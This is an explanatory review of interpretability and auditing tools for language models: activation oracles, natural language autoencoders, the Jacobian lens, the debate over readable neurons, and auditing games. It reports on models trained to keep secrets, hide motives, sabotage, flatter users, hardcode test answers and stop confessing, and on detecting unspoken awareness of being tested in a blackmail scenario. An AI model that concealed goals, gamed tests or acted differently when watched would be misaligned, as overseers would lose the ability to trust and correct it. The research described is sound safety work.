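An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first question mark is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation under study, *v*, to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, *h*:

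*h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|*

The formula scales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from different layers have a similar size. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. The formula then shrinks an activation *v* of (0, 20) to (0, 5), and adding this to *h* gives (3, 9).

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model was following or yes-or-no questions about a text. In about 600,000, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from, a task that needs no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

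Karvonen's team tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo set, each model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative, white-box or black-box. Their training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

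However, each oracle was trained from a version of the model without the secret. When other researchers trained oracles from models that already had an unwanted habit, the oracles rarely identified it. Developers don't always have an earlier version without the habit, because some habits emerge in the first stage of training.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) reported mostly disappointing results on safety-related tasks. In one test, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. A subtler problem was text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. The answer may be right, but an auditor could have got it by reading the transcript.

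To control for this, they gave a model 25 maths problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted the model's reasoning in both versions. An oracle that read more than these words should have answered differently for the two versions. It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The oracle did better in another test, in which they added a weak "pirate" steering vector to a model. It detected the change at a strength where a language model reading only the output did not.

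*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes part of the poor performance to how it was measured. Some oracles answer "No" to almost everything, so their accuracy looks like chance, but they give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The choice of measure can't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli's team reported an AUC of 0.60 on its own sycophancy test, though that test had only 20 prompts.

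Bauer's team also made oracles more specific and less likely to invent details, mainly by training them on better questions. A simpler remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases got an answer.

Agreement between samples doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. When Jakkli's team asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it suggested 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Anyone who relies on agreement should also check that the answer changes when the input does.

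### How a natural language autoencoder works

Supervised training for an oracle needs questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The NLA's text, which can be up to about 500 tokens long, replaces the few dictionary entries that an SAE uses to rebuild an activation.

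Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final linear step converts its last activation into a prediction. Training minimises

*loss = average of |h − R(z)|²*

where *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbaliser's text and *R(z)* is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

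*variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²*

where *h̄* is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄* and the loss is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. Always guessing the average activation would score 0.

Training has two stages, because a plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation where it expects a token. The first stage is supervised. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The researchers then train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

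The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the third. The reconstructor also learns from these explanations, but by ordinary training. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

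The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the supervised start, the explanations became gibberish while reconstruction improved. The supervised start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the explanations in ordinary English. Training could still have produced a private code between the two models within normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

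The most useful explanations suggest something nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

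Researchers can also steer the model by editing an explanation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The team replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered along the difference. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the explanation described something the model was using.

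*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an NLA to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. On the Taboo models, this revealed the secret word in most cases.

### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in general, claims about a text's subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject.

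The team also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim appeared. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. A likely reason is that a text's subject affects the activations at many tokens, so the verbaliser has several chances to pick it up. When details are missing, the verbaliser makes them up afresh each time. The team therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and checks individual claims against the text. But a consistent bias in the verbaliser would also produce repeated claims. And the test covered only claims about the text, because nobody can look up the right answer for a claim about the model's intentions.

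The verbaliser keeps producing invented details even though the reconstructor has to work from its descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging whether any particular claim was true.

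Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one openly released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. The right explanation of an activation scored higher than an explanation of some other activation in all 320 comparisons. When each explanation was instead compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing. A human would probably do worse, because the reconstructor can compare its result with the real activation. However, the originals were the NLA's own explanations, so some may also have contained false claims.

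Explanations may also include guesswork about the model's reasoning. In one test, models had to answer easy competition maths problems without writing out any steps. Explanations from openly released NLAs often contained the answer, but rarely a coherent way of reaching it. They also reconstructed the activations no better than text made up from the problem and the answer could. A verbaliser is a language model, so it can invent a plausible method once it has worked out roughly what the question was.

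In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a second language model acted as judge, rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which made them harder to fault but less informative. The judge didn't reward or penalise claims it couldn't check, including those about the inner state of the model being explained, so the improvement doesn't show that such claims are more reliable.

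All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. With further training, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. SAE researchers had the same problem when they measured progress by reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

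NLAs can still reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It almost always did better reading NLA explanations of its own activations than reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than that from the text alone. An NLA may therefore add little if auditors can give a transcript to a stronger model, and is more useful when the model under study is itself among the strongest. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that neither NLAs nor oracles helped an agent predict the effect of editing a prompt.

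### Detecting unspoken awareness of being tested

In the steering audits, the easiest sign that a model had recognised a test was a written statement from the model saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

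To turn such examples into a measurement, the team picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and produced an explanation for each. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. If any did, the transcript counted as showing that the model was aware of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the automatic judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

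Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction.

| Check | What changed | NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | 16 evaluations, compared with real conversations and coding sessions | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 |
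| Steering | A test-related vector added or subtracted on six evaluations | Rose and fell as expected on all six |
| Realism | Prompts from 11 evaluations rewritten to look like ordinary use | Equal or lower on all 11, though some differences could be chance |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it was being tested, so a count of written remarks would have missed all seven. For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. The NLA flagged two of them (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

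The researchers treat this 4% as a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. With only two flags in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation score just above 5% could result from false alarms alone. Flagging a transcript when any of its 50 explanations mentions a test also magnifies rare mistakes. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentions a test, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will be wrongly flagged.

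The three checks are not equally strong. Steering adds a vector made from prompts about testing, so a rise in measured awareness shows that the NLA can read that vector, but it is weaker evidence of what the model represents when nobody steers it. The realism check is closer to ordinary use. In one case, the team rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it, so the same task looked less like an exam.

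In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model wrote about it. These remarks took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed them. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the remarks often didn't mention a test. If an NLA's explanations don't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

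Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement to compare evaluations or versions of a prompt. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They accept that a linear probe might also work. Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, but the question may prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

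### How the Jacobian lens works

An NLA needs two trained language models, while the J-lens needs only one table of numbers per layer. Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because the model may represent the same concept along different directions at different depths.

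The J-lens first translates the activation into the form used at the last layer. To do this, researchers measure how a tiny change to each number in the middle layer affects each number in the last one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. It depends on the prompt, so they average it:

*J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions t and t′, with t′ at or after t*

Here *h(t)* is the activation at the chosen layer for token *t*, and *h_final(t′)* is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. The lens then gives a score to every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary:

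*scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))*

*W* is the model's output matrix, *norm* is its usual rescaling step, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities. If *J* leaves every activation unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and at the last layer the second number determines how likely the word "rugby" is. At a middle layer, the model stores the same concept in the first number, giving (2, 0). The logit lens reads only the second number, which is 0. If the averaged Jacobian *J* maps the first number to the second, multiplying by *J* gives (0, 2), and "rugby" appears near the top of the list.

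Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses it in one context. Including later tokens also matters, because a model may prepare a word well before writing it. The tuned lens, the trained version from 2023, learns to predict the model's final output, and the paper reports that this lens tends to skip the intermediate steps.

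In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

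The lens shows only part of what an activation contains. It can't directly name a concept that needs more than one token, although *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to score such phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise. In later layers, the words it finds strongly active account, in total, for at most 10% of the variation in an activation. The paper argues that this small part matters disproportionately for what a model can report and reason about. Even so, an auditor can't conclude that a concept is absent just because the lens doesn't show it.

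### The public review and a replication

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the J-lens paper publicly. The reviewer considered the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and wanted more data on how often it gives false positives. The reviewer rated the lens about as useful overall as an SAE, noting that it takes less compute to train but can label fewer concepts.

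A case in which a model read suspicious search results shows the difference between the two uses. The lens showed that the model was treating the results as a prompt injection, text planted to make it follow someone else's instructions. The reviewer had not considered this explanation before seeing the readout. An investigator could then test it by changing the search results and rerunning the model.

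The reviewer was less convinced by an experiment in which the researchers removed words such as "fake" from the model's internal representations and it then behaved worse. The researchers took this as a sign that recognising a test had kept the model's behaviour good. But the usual objection to steering applies, because the change also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what a model has already written affects what it does next. The reviewer found the evidence from two-step questions most persuasive. Swapping the unspoken result of the first step, such as the country in a question about its capital, changed the final answer.

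The reviewer and two students had already reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, because the paper's tests suggested that 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000. They also fitted the lens on a model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. That lens seemed to work, though they checked it less carefully. By comparison, the reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

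The replication also produced a new finding, which the reviewer calls preliminary. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Qwen has single tokens for such phrases, but English needs several, so the lens might have missed the same thing in a model with a mainly English vocabulary. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context of a sentence.

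NLAs also take more compute than the J-lens after training. The J-lens needs only a few multiplications for each activation, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one explanation could cover more text. This made it harder to recover a Taboo word, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply, but easier to spot that a model had invented a result, until the averaged stretch became longer than the invented passage. The J-lens and NLAs both need fitting to each model, although *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports adapting one verbaliser to other model families with a moderate drop in performance.

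A reader of the review tested whether the J-lens could detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a hint without mentioning it. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746, while a simple classifier based on word counts in the transcript scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the minimum the reader had set in advance. In a control with no hidden behaviour to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counted as chance, although the margin of error, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5. The result comes from one small model and one behaviour, but anyone who wants to use the lens as a monitor should first check how well a word-count classifier does on the same data.

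## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers built SAEs because they had concluded that most single neurons could not be read. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of the field, still presented this as settled. According to the overview, researchers had looked for neurons that each matched one concept and "quickly learned that nothing like that existed". In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this view at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, publicly changed his mind in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the best-known evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first training an SAE. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

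### The neuron that responds to cats and cars

In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of superposition. The old interpretation was that the network had too few neurons, so it stored two unrelated things in one, which worked because a picture rarely shows both. The pairing would then be arbitrary, and researchers would learn nothing from which things shared a neuron.

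Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. The technology journalist Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Researchers often study a neuron by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Inception v1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that this process tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responds to them. The team therefore constrained the process to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what pushed the neuron furthest in the negative direction. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activated the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

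Almost any two things share some property, so a label that covers both cats and cars is weak evidence on its own. This label is stronger evidence because it also covers flames and water jets, which would not follow from either "cat" or "car". A stricter test would fix the description first and then try it on new pointed and round objects.

The second classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. His team switched off connections and found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which include cars seen from the front. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit of this kind and, as far as he knows, nobody has published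 one.

### What happens when a network runs short of neurons

Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the network's architecture, which made its later layers learn badly. When he added architectural improvements that have since become common, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for several kinds.

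In a more extreme test, Gao Yunyi cut one early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the ten should have been unreadable mixtures of features. He reports that all ten were clear, though each covered more than the original neurons had, and that one replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

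Together, these results are good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. The theory predicts that features share neurons mainly when they are rarely active, because such features seldom interfere with each other. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the theory predicts little sharing among curve features. A language model has to store a vast number of facts that are each relevant to few inputs, so sharing neurons would help it much more.

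There is also evidence on the other side. Small artificial networks develop superposition during training when their features are rare. In Inception v1, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports SAE features for curves at angles that no known neuron covered, and others that split mixed neurons into simpler parts. However, it calls itself a very early report and does not test the finding systematically. Cammarata counters that SAE features respond to a several times broader range of inputs than neurons do. But larger dictionaries divide inputs more finely, so this comparison may depend on which SAE is used.

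Both sides may be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs it more, because every layer has to write to the same limited list of numbers. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and a mechanism to correct the errors would probably use more resources than it saved. Linsefors also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If this is right, neurons may be readable, but superposition would still affect probes, steering vectors and lenses, which usually work on the residual stream.

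### How Goodfire tested neurons in language models

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from one thing to a related thing, and then to another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

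In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The audit treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate poles. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The model, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people around him.

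Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with a more detailed study, of which Cammarata is a co-author. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its MLPs. A neuron in such a model multiplies two scores:

*activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)*

Here *x* is the input to the MLP, *g* and *u* are lists of weights, and SiLU(*z*) is *z* × sigmoid(*z*). The first score, *g · x*, works as a gate. When *g · x* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if *u · x* is 2 and about −5.7 if *u · x* is −2. When *g · x* is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of *u · x* give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3.

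To measure sparsity, the team set the weakest 92.2% of these activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

To work out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. The researchers tested how much a language model could do with the description alone.

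| Test | What the language model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether the neuron would fire in a passage | 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | Undid 73% of the damage that could be undone |
| Writing | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

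In the simulation test, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones. Suppose removing the neuron raises the loss by 10 units and a simulation could undo at most 8 of them. A score of 73% means the predictions undid about 5.8 units, which is 73% of the possible 8.

Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline. Any direction has some texts that activate it most, and a capable agent can often find a theme in them, so good descriptions of neurons show that neurons are special only if descriptions of random directions are clearly worse. In a similar test of SAEs, dictionaries held close to random values scored almost as well as trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a further control.

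### Potts, Hilton and Nanda

Some readers hailed Cammarata's essay as a major moment in the history of science, but several well-known researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

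Potts is not sceptical of the field as a whole, and called its pace of innovation "incredible" in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). The objection was fair, because the essay relied heavily on examples and preliminary audits. The November study partly answers it with measurements showing that short descriptions capture a good deal of what neurons do.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because describing most neurons is different from explaining most of what a model does. Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, and researchers might well label nearly all of them and still be unable to say how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Nanda's team judges methods by their results on practical problems, a standard that neither Goodfire piece was designed to meet.

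### How complete the descriptions are

Texts that activate a neuron are fairly easy to tell from random text. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would pass the detection test nearly every time and still miss the tornadoes. An auditor looking for rare bad behaviour would be most interested in this kind of exception.

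The 2.9% rise in loss may also be larger than it sounds. Bushnaq (2024) made this point about SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, explaining that the lower a model's loss already is, the more training compute it takes to reduce it a little further. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is due to text being unpredictable. A rise of 2.9% is 0.058, about a fifth of the remaining 0.3. Neurons still compare rather well with SAEs, because Bushnaq estimated that inserting an SAE at just one layer typically degrades performance as much as cutting training compute by at least 90%. But something a model does once in a million tokens barely affects average loss on ordinary text, so average loss can't show whether the discarded activations matter for rare behaviour.

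The choice of test texts matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well Goodfire's methods would work on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help a researcher better predict what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

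Descriptions based on what activates a neuron can miss its function altogether. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its automated description doesn't include the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that many mixtures are only apparent. The evidence also comes from outside Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, has discussed a possible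 acquisition or partnership with OpenAI.

### Neurons on safety tasks

In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their J-lens readouts, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, but most of those tested seemed only to hide it, and neurons helped to explain why.

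Teams that have labelled examples therefore have no reason to replace probes with neurons. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples, because a team could have a rough detector running the same day.

If neurons are enough, safety teams would no longer need to train a dictionary for each model, which would save compute and avoid reconstruction error. Two auditors of the same model would also be looking at the same units, which separately trained SAEs don't guarantee. Somebody would still have to describe each new model's neurons. Teams would also still need labelled data and test suites to choose neurons, set alarm thresholds and find out whether a probe does better. The data and tests would be just as useful if Cammarata turned out to be wrong.

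### An experiment that could decide it

The two views differ on where a model stores a rare concept. If reading individual neurons is enough, most of the concept's effect should come from strong activations of neurons whose descriptions relate to it. Under superposition, much of the effect could come from small contributions by many neurons with unrelated descriptions.

Researchers could test this with rare facts that a model learned in ordinary training. One team would describe all the neurons without knowing which facts the test would use. A second team would pick neurons for each fact from the descriptions alone, switch them off and check whether the model loses that fact and little else. The second team would do the same with SAE entries, and would switch off an equal number of random neurons as a control. If switching off the chosen neurons works as well as switching off the SAE entries,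 the SAE adds nothing in this test. If the model loses the fact only when the team removes a direction spread across apparently unrelated neurons, the neuron descriptions have missed something that an SAE might find.

Shone and Dunlap have come closest to this. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, which favours Cammarata's view. However, an auditor would have to pick out the important neurons from their descriptions beforehand, which is harder than recognising a connection once those neurons are known.

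## What interpretability tools add to an audit

Investigators can find a flaw in a model's internals much more easily when they already know what the flaw is. An auditing game removes this advantage. One group of researchers trains a model organism with a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is examine the model and report what they think is wrong. If some investigators have an interpretability tool and others don't, the difference in their success rates measures what the tool adds.

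### A hidden motive and an invented Oxford paper

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism that several later studies reuse. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators succeed if they find the motive behind these habits.

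Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and examined the model with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Success depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper.

In a second 2025 study, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching the training data. A laboratory can search its own data directly, and an outside auditor usually has neither the data nor an SAE trained on it.

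Researchers can also run an agent on the same game hundreds of times with different tools, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer.

A good auditing game includes some models with nothing wrong, because otherwise an investigator could succeed by accusing every model. In the test that Anthropic published in January 2026, a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the test covered only five models, and the sabotaging models had not learned to conceal what they were doing.

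### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the auditing game large enough to compare many tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible coding problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with synthetic documents describing it.

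Many of these models confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The team therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models to answer them without confessing. One version of this training only had the models imitate the cleaned-up answers, while a stronger version also penalised the original confessions. According to Anthropic, models trained on documents confessed on over half of new prompts before this training and on less than 2% after the stronger version. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

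The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It was run 16 times on each model with each tool. This scoring is generous, since one correct guess and nine wrong ones count as a success. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

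| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sends messages and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The reply must begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
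| The same three tools without a helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a steering vector made from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the model under study and gives the agent all the results.

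Text completion's lead depends heavily on how the models were trained. It succeeded on about 85% of the models trained on documents, which is consistent with how the tool works, by having a model continue documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have succeeded on only about 31% of the models trained on conversations.

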